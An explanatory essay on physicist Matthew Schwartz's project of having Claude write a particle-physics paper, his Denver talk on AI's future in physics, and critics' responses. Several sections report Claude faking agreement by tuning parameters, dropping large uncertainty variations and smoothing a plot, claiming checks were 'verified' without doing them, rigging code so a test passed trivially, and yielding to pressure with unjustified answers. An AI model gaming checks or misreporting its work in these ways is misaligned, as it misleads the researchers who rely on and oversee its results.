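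LLMs tend to lose track of long projects, so he began with a plan. Claude, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.0 each proposed one. He had the models merge the best ideas, and Claude broke the result down into 102 tasks in seven stages, running from the geometry of the collision through the factorization formula and the resummation to the documentation. Claude wrote up each task in its own file and summarized each stage, so that it could look up earlier work instead of keeping everything in one long conversation. Each stage took 15 to 35 minutes, and the first pass took about two and a half hours.

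Schwartz had to supervise even this part. Claude said it was ready for the second stage after doing only seven of the first stage's 14 tasks, and he had to point out the other seven. Later it crashed mid-task and lost its context. From then on he had it do one task at a time, write the summary and wait for him to review it.

Claude also got an old Fortran program called EVENT2 to generate simulated collisions, and wrote scripts to analyse the output. It had trouble with factors of 2 and with sorting the results into bins, but after a few attempts the theory and the simulation agreed. By the end of the third day, Claude had completed 65 tasks and written a 20-page draft with equations, plots and references. The draft looked professional, and Schwartz started to read it.

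### Plots that were too good

Schwartz soon found that the agreement was partly artificial. In his words, Claude had "faked results, hoping I wouldn't notice". Asked to confirm that the draft contained all the results from its task files, Claude reported that a formula in the draft was wrong. When Schwartz questioned an odd-looking term containing ln 3, it answered that it had been "just masking the problem". It had been adjusting parameters until the curves matched, without looking for the mistakes that made them differ, so a reader who looked only at the plots would have been misled.

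The worst case came a few days later, when Claude could no longer find any errors and produced a plot with an uncertainty band. Theorists estimate such a band by varying the energy scales they have to choose in the calculation and recording how much the answer changes. Schwartz had asked for separate variations of the hard, jet and soft scales. Claude dropped the hard variations because they came out too large, then altered the curve to make it smoother. The plot looked just as a specialist would have hoped. Schwartz then decided he would have to check every step himself. He noted that he would have had to do the same for a student's first project, but that no student would have given him a complete draft after three days and told him it was perfect.

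A still deeper mistake was in the factorization formula at the start of the paper, and everything after it depended on that formula. Claude had carried over part of it from a different physical system without adapting it. Schwartz also missed the mistake at first, because the formula looked natural. He doesn't name the other system, but the wrong part was the jets, so Claude had probably used a jet function that depends only on mass, as in the earlier work on heavy jet mass. Schwartz needed hours to find the mistake. He then told Claude in two sentences that its treatment of the jets was wrong and that it had to derive a new jet function from scratch. Claude did so and recalculated the results that depended on it.

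This episode is the clearest example of how Schwartz and Claude divided the work. Claude could do the derivation once someone told it which part to redo, but it could not find the fault because, according to Schwartz, it had already concluded that the formula was right.

### How he found the other errors

Claude did not know which checks a specialist would make, so Schwartz took it through the standard ones. One concerns the energy that theorists pick to separate the formula's hard, jet and soft functions. The choice is arbitrary and must not affect the answer, so the changes it causes in the three functions have to cancel out. Another check undoes the resummation by expanding the result in powers of the force's strength. The first terms should then agree with those that Catani and Webber found, and with the simulation. Each check turned up errors in the equations or the code. Claude did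 each one in about five minutes after a brief prompt. Schwartz estimated that a student who did not know a check might need two weeks for it.

Claude's checks of its own work were much less reliable. It often wrote "verified" without checking anything. When Schwartz asked it to confirm that the formulas expanded correctly, it repeatedly produced documents that looked like verifications but contained coefficients that were not in the paper. In one piece of code, it replaced the resummation formula with a simpler one, the known logarithms multiplied by a damping factor. Setting the damping factor to 1 automatically gives back the known logarithms, so the code passed the test without containing the right physics. Finding this took hours of debugging. Claude also tended to stop after finding one error, so Schwartz kept telling it to check again until it found nothing new. He added a rule to its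 configuration file requiring it to either show a calculation or write "I don't know".

Schwartz also found that if he kept pressing, Claude would eventually give him the answer he seemed to want, even an unjustified one. Repeated questions could therefore turn up real errors or produce false agreement, and he needed an independent way to tell which had happened.

He had Claude write out every calculation in more detail than the paper needed and gave the results to GPT and Gemini. GPT and Claude caught errors in each other's work. In the draft, Claude had stated, without deriving it, that soft radiation raises *C* in proportion to its energy. When he made Claude start again from first principles, it found that the effect depends on the square of the momentum leaving the plane. GPT's solution to the hardest integral, which was part of the soft function, then completed the calculation.

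He took agreement among all three models as a good sign, but in a few places all three had missed the same terms. None could properly apply MS-bar, a standard convention for removing infinities, which left a stray log(4π). The models that checked Hsu's paper had also all missed its main flaw. Models trained on much the same textbooks and articles can miss the same things, so agreement among three of them is weaker evidence than agreement among three independent specialists.

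Some slips remained in the paper, at least in the version dated 7 January. Substituting its first-order expression for *R* into its formula for the curve gives an ln²*c* term twice as large as the one printed in the next step. The main text also gives the product of two jet directions as 3, while the appendix has the correct value, 3/2. The final coefficient of ln²*c* matches Catani and Webber's and fits the simulation, so these are probably mistakes in the write-up that don't affect the result. Schwartz describes chasing the same kind of error, in factors of 2 and in conventions, through draft after draft.

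### The finished paper

Getting the results right took about a week, and after that only the text and figures needed work. Schwartz considers the paper a valuable contribution, mainly because new factorization theorems are rare. Duraisamy writes in *The final few feet*, a blog post about the experiment, that he asked physicists he knows and they confirmed it was no toy demonstration. The prediction near the shoulder has an uncertainty of 15 to 20 per cent, comparable to other calculations at this level of accuracy. The paper also corrects a misprinted formula in an earlier article.

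Schwartz says experiments can test the paper's predictions, and that a follow-up project is comparing them with data. According to the paper, however, few collisions have *C* near 3/4, so the existing measurements there, from CERN's old electron–positron collider, are sparse. A precise test would need one of the larger colliders that physicists have proposed.

Schwartz is the paper's only author because the preprint server where he posted it does not accept LLMs as authors, but the title page lists Claude as "AI research assistant". A statement at the end credits Claude with all the calculations, including the soft function, and gives Schwartz full responsibility for the content. According to the essay, however, GPT solved the hardest integral of the soft function. The paper thanks GPT and Gemini only for "helpful contributions".

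According to an appendix to the essay, the project took 270 sessions, 51,248 messages, 110 drafts and about 40 hours of computer time for the simulations. Claude took in about 27.5 million tokens, the word fragments that LLMs work with, and produced 8.6 million. Schwartz estimated that he spent 50 to 60 hours supervising.

Schwartz cannot have typed most of the 51,248 messages, since over 50 to 60 hours that would be one about every four seconds. The count presumably includes automatic exchanges in which Claude ran a program or opened a file and received the result. Critics have taken the count as a sign of how much help Claude needed, and one anonymous commenter on a physics blog complained that Schwartz had to interact with it "an absurd amount of times". The hours are the better measure of his effort, although it is unclear from Pattison's account whether they include the calculations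 he did privately.

### Testing the factor of ten

Schwartz estimated that the project would have taken him three to five months without AI, and one to two years with a second-year student. He then wrote that AI had "accelerated my own research tenfold". Comparing each estimate with the two weeks he actually spent gives quite different factors:

| What Schwartz compares it with | His estimate | Speed-up over two weeks |
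|---|---|---|
| Working alone without AI | 3 to 5 months | about 6.5 to 11 |
| Working with a second-year student | 1 to 2 years | 26 to 52 |

The tenfold claim therefore matches the upper end of his estimate for working alone. The middle of that range, four months, gives a factor of nearly 9. His estimates for writing the paper with a student imply a factor far above ten, though people have sometimes applied the tenfold figure to that comparison.

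These factors compare calendar time, and they change when measured in hours of Schwartz's own work. If he meant three to five months of full-time research, at 40 hours a week, he would have worked roughly 520 to 870 hours, about 9 to 17 times the 50 to 60 hours he spent supervising Claude. A professor with teaching and other projects might not have spent nearly so many hours on it, which would make the saving smaller. A supervisor who meets a student for an hour a week spends about 50 hours in one year and 100 in two. On that assumption, Claude delivered the paper much sooner than a student would have but saved Schwartz little or none of his own time.

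Only the two weeks and the 50 to 60 hours come from the experiment. The figures they are compared with are one expert's guesses about what would have happened otherwise, made after he knew how the project had turned out. He is well placed to guess because he co-wrote the papers that this one extends, but researchers often underestimate how long a calculation will take. If he did so here, the true speed-up was larger than he says.

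Schwartz's rules may also have slowed the work. He could not correct a sentence or move a label on a plot himself, and he spent much of his time telling Claude to do it. By March he had dropped the rule for writing, because he enjoys writing and it helps him think. In *AI*, a short blog post recommending Schwartz's essay, Bernstein (2026) points out that Claude Code had also improved since December. Bernstein had been estimating a threefold gain in his own work, and he found both that and the tenfold figure astonishing. His estimate is as informal as Schwartz's and concerns different work, so it cannot be used to correct the tenfold figure, but it does illustrate that the gain varies between users.

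The choice of project matters more than any of this. Schwartz picked a problem that he knew he could solve, with a method he had helped to invent and a simulation to test the answer against. This was sensible, because he could not have judged Claude's work otherwise. But the factor of ten therefore applies to a problem on which he could recognise a wrong formula, and even there he needed hours to do it. Someone without his background might have finished sooner by accepting the third day's draft, which was wrong. Duraisamy makes a similar point more favourably. He thinks AI now brings people to within a few feet of a solution, but that no agent could yet replace the hours of expert checking that covered the remaining distance.

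The experiment also does not show that Schwartz produces ten times as much physics. By March he was using LLMs for all of his research, usually on four or five projects at once, and people were asking why he did not publish a paper every two weeks. He answered that he saw no reason to, and that he was learning a great deal and trying more ambitious problems, "most of which fail". A project that fails quickly may still have been worth trying, but a speed-up measured on one success does not account for the failures. Only studies of many researchers can show how the tools affect the pace of a whole field.

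### Natelson's criticisms

Two days after the essay appeared, Douglas Natelson, a physicist at Rice University, responded on his blog with *AI and the practice of theoretical physics* (Natelson, 2026). He had no doubt that AI speeds up certain kinds of work, and he agreed with Schwartz that everyone should watch where it is going. But he noted that Schwartz was "not exactly unbiased", since Schwartz was writing on the website of the company that makes Claude and told readers that a $20-a-month subscription would change their lives. This is a good reason to want independent confirmation, though the essay also reports Claude's failures, and most of what people know about its faked plots and false verifications comes from Schwartz himself.

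Natelson also argued that the tools work best in areas that physicists have already explored well. A colleague of his had tried them on little-studied problems in higher dimensions and found them much less effective. In the comments, Matthew Foster added that many of the great theoretical advances of the 20th century relied on effectively zero- or one-dimensional models, which are simple enough to solve. Many systems in two or more dimensions may have no such shortcut, and the size of a direct calculation grows extremely fast. Another commenter gave an example from the physics of electrons in certain materials, where a calculation for three particles involves a matrix with about 300 rows and columns. For 12 particles the matrix has a billion of each, and for 27 it has 10²², more than any conceivable ordinary computer could hold.

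This limit applies to human physicists as well, so it does not show that LLMs are worse than people at such problems, but it does suggest that a faster assistant would help less with them. The C-parameter calculation was long but manageable, and most of the time Claude saved would have gone into steps that specialists already knew how to do. Schwartz would probably accept much of this, since he chose the project for those reasons. An anonymous commenter asked how many problems Schwartz had tried before he found one that worked, which the essay does not say. If he tried several, the success took longer than two weeks.

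Natelson's remaining complaint was that Schwartz did not discuss the tools' financial cost, energy use or environmental damage. The essay gives the number of tokens but not their price. *The Vibe Physics Human Moat*, a commentary on Substack, argues that 36 million tokens are far more than a $20 subscription would cover, so a student who followed Schwartz's advice could not repeat his experiment. This judgement came from Claude, and the commentary shows no prices, so it is weak evidence of the amount. The financial cost would have to be very large to outweigh saving a professor several months, but it matters more to someone paying personally.

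### The forecast for March 2027

Schwartz wrote that AI was "not doing end-to-end science yet" and that Claude was sloppy enough that only an expert could judge its results. He estimated that models had reached the level of a first-year physics PhD student around August 2025, when GPT-5 could do the coursework for almost any course at Harvard, and that of a second-year student by December. "By blunt extrapolation", he expected them to reach the level of a finished PhD or a postdoctoral researcher around March 2027.

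He doesn't show how he got this date, but the arithmetic is easy to reconstruct. The models had moved up by one year of study in four months. A student who finishes in five or six years has three or four left after the second. At the same pace, the models would cover those years in another 12 to 16 months from December 2025, finishing between December 2026 and April 2027. The extrapolation rests on only two points, both of them one professor's impressions. It also assumes that every year of a doctorate is the same kind of step, although students have to find their own problems in the later years.

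Schwartz saw this gap himself. He thought that LLMs were already "profoundly creative", a description Natelson called provocative, but that they lacked taste, meaning a sense of which research directions are likely to lead somewhere before anyone pursues them. He had acquired his own taste through many years of research and did not know how a model would do so. He thought experts might have to train the models, or the models might train themselves. The forecast is therefore that models will acquire taste on schedule, with no explanation of how.

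By late 2026 the models were far better at calculation than a second-year student. Kagan-Kans reports that in October a Turkish physicist had Claude Opus 5.5 redo the core of his doctoral thesis, which had taken him a year and 500 pages of hand calculations. Claude took ten hours. A thesis available online may have been in the training data, so new results are better evidence. *Yes, Claude can do Nine Loops* (von Hippel, 2026) describes one. Von Hippel, a former theorist who writes 4gravitons, had challenged AI companies to do a calculation in his old field that seemed out of reach because of its size, and Claude did it within a month. Anthropic's *Claude solves two open problems in the physics of black holes* (2026) describes how Claude Fable 5.2 solved two open problems about black holes and quantum gravity in November.

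On technical skill, then, Schwartz's forecast looks cautious. There is much less evidence that the models have acquired taste, and his own later work is mixed evidence. In *Claude-shaped science*, an essay from October, Schwartz (2026) explains that he stopped fighting Claude and let it find problems that suited it. This led him to build BootLoops, a toolkit for exact calculations. Similar calculations turn up in many sciences, and Claude found uses for the toolkit in ecology, population genetics and a dozen other fields. At first the connections were often correct but of little scientific interest, and Schwartz brought in specialists from those fields to steer the work towards questions they cared about.

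## March 2026: Schwartz, Ginsberg and the career session in Denver

Schwartz spoke in Denver a few days before Anthropic published his essay. The session, "Navigating the AI revolution: future-proofing your science career", lasted three hours and drew a crowd of early-career physicists. The official APS programme lists four invited talks and a closing panel discussion.

Malachi Schram of the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory spoke first. Schram's *From Narrow AI to Autonomous Systems* predicted that agents would take over whole research projects, from reading the literature and forming hypotheses to running the instruments. Hilary Egan then described her move from astrophysics to applied AI. According to its abstract, her talk, *From Physics Research to AI Impact*, would offer lessons about changing careers. Chua reported, however, that both speakers mainly stressed how fast AI for specialised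 tasks was developing, with examples such as finding ways to retrofit older buildings.

Schwartz spoke third. The abstract of his talk, *10,000 Einsteins: AI and the Future of Physics*, compared LLMs to strong undergraduates and capable graduate students, but his claims in Denver went much further. Ginsberg spoke last, under the title "Beyond the Hype", and gave his own views rather than Google DeepMind's.

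Schwartz had been making his case since at least August 2024, when he presented it at a workshop in Boston and then in a public lecture at the Aspen Center for Physics. His workshop slides explain the arguments in more detail than the reports from Denver.

### Tenfold growth

Schwartz said in Denver that the machines were "still growing by roughly 10 times each year" and that people were not getting much smarter, which made the audience laugh. He measured a model's intelligence by its number of parameters.

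The comparison with people depends on synapses, the connections between neurons in a brain. Their strengths change as an animal learns, so they are a rough counterpart to a network's parameters. Schwartz (2024), in *10,000 Einsteins*, gave humans about 150 trillion synapses, the extinct human species *Homo erectus* 70 trillion and cats 10 trillion. He concluded that biological intelligence doubles in about a million years, and described both kinds of growth with the same formula:

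*I* = *I*₀e^(*t*/Γ)

Here *I*₀ is the initial intelligence, *t* is the elapsed time, and Γ is the time intelligence takes to grow by a factor of about 2.7. Schwartz took Γ to be roughly a year for machines and a million years for biology. He put GPT-4 at 170 trillion parameters, about as many as a human has synapses, and concluded that machines were just then reaching human-level intelligence.

The figure for GPT-4 is very doubtful, and Schwartz put a question mark after it. OpenAI has never published the model's parameter count. The most common unofficial estimate is about 1.8 trillion, which is a hundredth of Schwartz's figure and less than the number of synapses in a cat's brain. His other figures rise from 94 million parameters in 2018 to 175 billion in 2020 and 540 billion in 2022, so the size of the largest model only tripled in the last two of those years.

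He also wrote that a brain performing 10¹⁶ operations a second would complete 10²² in a 100-year life, compared with 10²⁵ for training an LLM. The LLM's thousandfold advantage came from an arithmetic mistake. A hundred years is about 3 billion seconds, so the brain's total should be about 3 × 10²⁵.

Parameter count would be a poor proxy for intelligence even with more accurate figures. If equal numbers of parameters and synapses meant equal intelligence, machines would have caught up with people in 2024 and, at tenfold growth, would have been about 40 times ahead by the Denver meeting. Schwartz did not believe this. In December he had compared Claude to a second-year student, and in Denver he still thought machines might take up to five years to overtake people.

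Figures from December 2026 make continued tenfold growth in size look unlikely. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that most of the Claude models released that year had taken fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for every token of text. Within that limit, a model with 170 trillion parameters could be trained on only about 100 billion tokens, a third of what OpenAI used for GPT-3 in 2020. Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, so their total size can be larger than this suggests. A commenter on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong, pointed out that Anthropic's largest models could have used more, since McCandlish said only "most".

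Even the companies' spending has grown more slowly than tenfold a year. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, You's analysis for the research group Epoch AI, puts the growth at about fourfold a year for Anthropic and threefold for OpenAI. Anthropic spent $433 million on computing in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. These sums include computing used to serve customers, so they do not measure the size of any one model.

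Size has also become a poor guide to what a model can do. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, discusses a related measure, the loss after pretraining, which is the text-prediction stage of training. In its usual form it is

loss = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ)/*n*

where *p*₁ is the probability that the model gave to the first token of a text before seeing it, *p*₂ the probability it gave to the second, and so on. A perfect predictor would have a loss of zero. Larger models trained on more text generally have a lower loss. But Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, points out that the loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage that rewards correct solutions. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news report on the article, lists figures for four OpenAI models:

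| Model | Pretraining loss | Score on a capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

OpenAI called GPT-4.5 its largest model when it came out. It was the best of the four at predicting text, yet o1 and o3 scored higher because OpenAI had trained them by reinforcement learning to reason through problems at length. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet likewise had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140.

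Model size fails as a proxy for ability, but mostly in a way that helps Schwartz's case, because the models improved faster than their size would suggest. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* combines many benchmarks into one index. The best score rose almost twice as fast in the two years to late 2025 as in the two years before. The acceleration began around April 2024, about when companies turned to reinforcement learning. Schwartz's slides also contained a better argument than the one about size. They cited an estimate that better algorithms alone double the effectiveness of training every 6 to 14 months, or increase it roughly two- to fourfold a year. McCandlish expects progress to speed up further as AI does more of the research on algorithms.

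Epoch's index does not support Schwartz's five-year timeline, because it has no level marked for human intelligence that the models could cross. It also has no natural zero, so a model can score 15 points more than another but cannot be "ten times as intelligent". By June, Schwartz was making his point without numbers. In the abstract of a keynote called *The Evolution of Science in the Age of AI*, he wrote that the bots were still getting smarter and "we are not", and that the world had already entered the era of artificial general intelligence.

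Two anonymous commenters on Natelson's post, *AI and the practice of theoretical physics*, challenge even this version. One, who had seen the talk, predicts that AI will stop improving once its trainers can no longer outsmart it. This is unconvincing where a computer can mark the answers. AlphaZero, a chess program Schwartz mentions in his slides, became far better than any human by playing against itself. The objection is stronger for abilities that nobody knows how to mark automatically. The other commenter points out that second-year students now do things that students a century ago could not, because they have better tools. People may not be getting smarter, but they can do more and more with machines, and Schwartz's most hopeful argument relies on that.

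### Ten thousand Einsteins

The argument gave the talk its title. Schwartz had used the same title in Aspen on 28 August 2024, the date given in Aspen Chamber's *Public Physics Talk* (2024). The announcement of that lecture, *10,000 Einsteins: AI and the Future of Theoretical Physics*, predicted that AI would help researchers match the brilliance of thousands of Einsteins. It ended with a note that AI had enhanced the text.

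If talent for physics follows a bell curve, most physicists are near the middle and very few are far to the right. If AI makes everyone better, the whole curve moves to the right. Schwartz said in Denver that this could produce 10,000 Einsteins a century instead of one.

The number sounds absurd, but on a bell curve a moderate shift has an enormous effect at the far end. Statisticians measure distance from the middle in standard deviations. About one person in six is more than one standard deviation above average, and about one in 44 is more than two above. If an Einstein is one person in ten million, the threshold is 5.20 standard deviations above average. For 10,000 times as many people to pass it, it must become as easy to reach as the one-in-a-thousand level is now, which is 3.09 above average. The necessary shift is the difference between the two, about 2.11. Smaller shifts also have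 large effects:

| Shift in standard deviations | Einsteins per ten million people |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 13 |
| 1 | about 130 |
| 1.5 | about 1,100 |
| 2 | about 6,900 |
| 2.11 | 10,000 |

A shift of 2.11 is still a large effect for a tool to have. It would raise the median physicist to a level that only about one in 57 reaches today. The required shift also depends on how rare an Einstein is. If Einsteins are one in a million, 10,000 times as many would be one in a hundred, which requires a shift of 2.43.

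The calculation assumes that AI helps everyone equally, but an experiment cited in Schwartz's own slides suggests otherwise. Dell'Acqua and colleagues at Harvard Business School found that, with AI, the weaker half of a group of management consultants improved by 43 per cent and the stronger half by 17 per cent. Schwartz called AI a "skill-leveler" for this reason. Levelling skill narrows the curve as well as moving it, and the number of people at the top end is very sensitive to the width. If the average rises by 2.11 standard deviations but the spread shrinks by a fifth, there are about 560 Einsteins per ten million people instead of 10,000. If the average rises by one standard deviation with the same reduction in spread, there are no more Einsteins than before. Most physicists would be better at their jobs in either case, which would be valuable, but it is a different benefit from the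 one in the title.

Schwartz also has to assume that talent is a single quantity. A model might greatly improve a physicist's algebra without improving the judgement that led Einstein to ask what a falling person would feel. Nobody can check whether talent still follows a bell curve five standard deviations from the mean, because there are almost no people there to count.

If there were 10,000 Einsteins, only one could be the first to discover special relativity, and many of the others would have the same idea a little later. This duplication is more likely if they all consult the same few models. Extra talent would help more where there are many separate problems to solve than where everyone is waiting for the same measurement.

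Schwartz's slide has a third curve, to the right of the one for AI-assisted humans, for AI working alone. He expected people with AI to do best in the short term, and machines to suggest and solve the problems themselves in the long term. If his five-year forecast is right, the period of the 10,000 Einsteins could end before most of the students in the audience have permanent jobs.

### Cats, chess and a final theory

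Schwartz thinks particle theory may have stalled because the remaining problems are too hard for people. In Denver he suggested that humans may be incapable of understanding a theory of everything, just as cats will never understand chess. As reasons, his slides list some human limits that a computer doesn't have. People can hold only five to nine concepts in mind at once, they prefer equations that look simple, and they draw complicated things in two dimensions because they have eyes, although eyes have nothing to do with particle physics.

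These are real limits, but physicists already work around them. Nobody holds all of general relativity in working memory, so people write the equations down, give long expressions short names and work through one part at a time. A cat can do none of this, and cannot ask a better player to explain a move. The analogy shows that a mind can be too limited for a subject, but not that human minds are too limited for this one. That depends on whether a final theory can be broken into pieces small enough for people to follow, which nobody knows.

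The same issue came up at Harvard on 16 April, in the panel discussion that Pattison reported. The moderator, the physicist Christopher Stubbs, wondered whether an AI would one day announce that it understood quantum gravity but that people were not smart enough to follow the explanation. Schwartz said he expected this to happen "sooner rather than later". Douglas Finkbeiner, a Harvard astronomer on leave at Anthropic, was more hopeful. He said the tools for keeping up with the frontier were improving too, and he "wouldn't count humans out".

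Schwartz thinks a theory of physics that no human understands would still be worth having, though he admits it is not what physicists want. He wrote in the slides that he does not understand the proof of Fermat's last theorem but is glad that somebody does, and he asked whether it matters that this somebody is human. Most people already rely on simplified accounts by authors who know the details. A machine could write such accounts for physicists and find practical uses for the theory. It might explain things better than physicists do. Nichol Furey, a mathematical physicist at the Humboldt University of Berlin, told Malone in *AI's black box problem* that authors in her field are often needlessly opaque, while AI systems tailor their writing to the audience.

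Other physicists in Malone's Physics World feature care more about whether a result is reliable than whether they can see how a machine reached it. David Sutherland, a theorist at the University of Glasgow, puts reproducibility above interpretability. Admir Greljo of the University of Basel says people could repeat an AI's calculations and test its predictions.

How far this works depends on the prediction. Schwartz's slides give two examples of what a machine with a final theory might do. In the first, it calculates the fine-structure constant, which sets the strength of electromagnetism, from scratch. Experimentalists have measured this number to at least nine digits. If the machine's theory had no adjustable numbers and reproduced all nine digits, physicists would have excellent reason to believe it without understanding it.

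The second example is predicting how a black hole finishes evaporating. A black hole as heavy as the Sun would take more than 10⁶⁰ years to evaporate, so nobody can observe the outcome. Physicists would have to trust the theory because it had succeeded elsewhere, or because they could follow the argument. The same is true of most of quantum gravity, so Stubbs asked about a subject in which physicists would find it hardest to do without understanding.

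Formal proof offers a partial solution. When a proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, people can trust that the conclusion follows from the assumptions without reading the whole proof. But Lean can't check whether the assumptions describe nature. Hsu's mistake was similar, since it concerned what his condition meant. Someone still has to understand the theory well enough to know what its statements mean.

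Schwartz's own experiment is also a warning against relying on a machine's explanations, since he caught Claude's faked results only because he knew the subject. A physicist who understood the machine's work as little as a cat understands chess could not have caught them. Later models may be more honest, but a reader who cannot follow the physics would need another way to know that.

Many people go into physics because they want to know why the world is as it is, and a machine that only produced correct numbers, however reliable, would not tell them. A simplified account would give them some understanding, perhaps as much as most people now get from a good popular book on relativity.

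### The consensus answer

Ginsberg disagreed strongly with Schwartz about whether AI could advance physics. He argued that LLMs give the consensus response to hard questions, while physicists are at their best when they give a different one. Asking questions, he said, is "the essence of being a good physicist" and "at least so far, 100% our domain". APS News quotes him as saying that LLMs were "currently" incapable of departing from the consensus, so he was not claiming that the limit was permanent.

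His view has an obvious basis, since a model that learns to predict text learns what people usually write, which on most questions is the accepted answer. But reinforcement learning can reward a right answer even if it rarely appears in the training text. A user can also ask for twenty ideas instead of one and discard the common ones.

The evidence from tests of LLMs' originality is mixed. Schwartz's slides cite the Torrance test of creative thinking, which asks people for unusual uses of a water bottle, for example, or the problems that being invisible for a day might cause. GPT-4 scored higher than 99 per cent of humans, so it was clearly not confined to the most common answers. But unlike ideas in physics, answers on the test do not have to agree with experiment.

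A more relevant test used research proposals. In 2024 Chenglei Si and colleagues at Stanford asked specialists in language processing to write project ideas. Other specialists reviewed these alongside an LLM's ideas, without knowing which were which, and rated the LLM's as more novel but slightly less feasible. But when the team had the LLM generate 4,000 ideas, only about 200 were distinct. In a follow-up, 43 researchers carried out some of the projects, and ratings fell much more for the LLM's ideas than for the human ones. These studies used older models and a different field, but they suggest that a model can easily sound original and has more difficulty producing an original idea that works.

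Krys's small test on the gluon problem, in which Claude needed strong hints, points the same way and is closer to physics.

By the end of 2026 Ginsberg's claim about answers no longer held. *数学已被AI攻陷，物理学还能撑多久？* (2026), an article by the Chinese science outlet Guokr, describes that autumn's results in mathematics. In September OpenAI solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, each of which carries a million-dollar prize. In October it announced several hundred further results. In November Claude and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 that many mathematicians regarded as the most important open problem in their field. The conjecture is that the nontrivial zeros of a particular function, which determine how irregularly the prime numbers are spread, all lie on a single line.

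Most mathematicians already believed the hypothesis, so in one sense Claude confirmed the consensus. But generations of experts had failed to find a proof, so a system that could only repeat what most people had written could not have produced one. The proof is also certain to be correct but hard for people to take in. It ran to about 17 million lines of Lean, which would take more than six months to read at one line a second without sleeping. A version of 76,000 lines appeared within days, and the mathematician Michael Rubinstein checked both by computer and confirmed that they were correct. A result that people cannot follow at first may therefore become easier to follow once someone works on the presentation.

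These proofs do not settle the other half of Ginsberg's argument, about choosing which questions to ask. The models showed that they could answer some of the hardest questions anyone had asked, but people had chosen those questions for them. Bernhard Riemann posed his problem 167 years before Claude helped to solve it, and everyone in the field already knew it was worth solving. Each Millennium problem comes with a precise statement and a prize.

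The line between the two is less sharp than it sounds, though. To prove a famous conjecture, a mathematician or a model has to invent many smaller statements that might help, choose which to try and drop those that lead nowhere. This is a kind of asking questions, and the models must have become good at it. It is easier than choosing a research problem because the goal is fixed. A smaller statement is useful if it brings the proof closer, and Lean accepts or rejects the finished proof.

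Physicists often don't start with a precise statement to prove. "What is the quantum theory of gravity?" is not one, and part of the work is to find out what would count as an answer. Kagan-Kans drew this contrast with mathematics in November, and noted that the biggest questions in physics are so open that it is unclear how quickly AI can help with them. The latest models had almost completely solved a set of unpublished problems from Suvrat Raju, a theorist in Bengaluru. Raju told Kagan-Kans that people could keep asking AI about open research, "but that's not an evaluation".

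### Agreement on taste

In the panel discussion at the end of the session, the four speakers seemed to agree on what people contribute to physics, which some called taste and others called creativity or asking good questions. Schwartz had already said in his talk that choosing problems was the fundamental human ability that AI had not yet mastered. Once someone specifies a problem clearly, he added, "the solution will be almost automatic". He and Ginsberg therefore disagreed more about how reassured physicists should be than about what the models could do in March 2026.

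In 2024 Schwartz had tried to define what makes a question interesting, and his slides list four criteria: it connects to nature, progress on it is possible, someone else found it interesting, or it is related to something someone else found interesting. He wrote that recognising such questions was a much harder problem for machine learning than solving well-defined ones, and his answer to whether it could do so was "Not yet. But soon."

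Half of this list is about other people's opinions. A model could probably learn those opinions from the papers physicists write and cite, but it would then be learning the consensus about what is interesting, which is what Ginsberg warned against. In *Philosophy of Autonomous Science*, Krenn and Champion (2026) propose turning aims such as curiosity, surprise, interest and novelty into goals that a computer can calculate and that are not tied to a human point of view. A machine with such goals might escape the fashions of the field, but it might also pursue questions no physicist cares about, as Claude did at first when it looked for uses for Schwartz's BootLoops toolkit.

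Taste in research problems is also hard to train. A computer can check a proof immediately, so a model can attempt thousands of them and learn from the results. A good choice of research problem may take years to produce results, and a bad one may fail for unrelated reasons. Egan told APS News that AI lacks the rapid feedback and large amounts of data it would need to learn to predict complex experiments. It also lacks them for learning taste. In theoretical physics, faster models could shorten the wait by trying many problems to see which ones produce results, but they cannot shorten it when the answer depends on a new experiment.

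Schwartz and Ginsberg nevertheless independently predicted that AI may learn to ask good questions within the next decade. Chua points out that this could undermine the main argument for the value of humans in science. Part of that argument would still hold if, as she suggests, the speakers meant questions that humans find interesting, because people would still judge which ones are. But judging a machine's questions is a smaller job than thinking of them, and it might not need many physicists.

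## March 2026 onward: AI in experiments, and how far experiment limits the speed-up

Schwartz and Ginsberg disagreed about who would come up with the ideas in physics. Most of the AI work that attendees described in Denver dealt with data, and it caused much less dispute. Experimentalists and data scientists gave AI tasks whose results they could check, so they didn't have to decide whether it was creative. But faster analysis doesn't speed up building detectors or making telescope observations, and some physicists think these hold their field back more than a shortage of ideas does.

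### Galaxies, fireflies and code

Simona Mei's 70 per cent cut in contamination from image artefacts is typical. She told APS News that it let researchers concentrate on analysing their data instead of refining the code that detects objects. Batbayar's *Deep Learning for Classification of Low Surface Brightness Galaxies* reports that faint, diffuse galaxies are especially easy to confuse with artefacts. Batbayar's network sorted the two with 90.7 per cent accuracy, and had most trouble with galaxies that the human labellers had found ambiguous. The benefit of a 70 per cent cut depends on how many artefacts there were at first. If 10 of every 100 candidates were artefacts, 3 would remain among 93.

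An earlier paper from Mei's group, *YOLO-CL cluster detection in the Rubin/LSST DC2 simulations* (Grishin, Mei and colleagues, 2024), explains in detail how such a network works, though it is not the source of that figure. The group searched for galaxy clusters, the largest structures that gravity holds together. Astronomers usually look for clusters in catalogues that list each galaxy's brightness, colour and estimated distance, and any errors in the catalogue carry over into the search. YOLO-CL searches the images directly instead. The group adapted it from YOLO ("You only look once"), a network that finds objects in pictures.

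The group wanted to know how the network would perform on images from the Vera Rubin telescope in Chile, which had not yet begun its survey. They used a detailed simulation of the survey, but it contained only 2,342 suitable clusters and training required at least 10,000, so they added real images of 24,406 clusters from an older survey. They used half of the images for training and half for validation, which means testing the network on clusters it had not seen.

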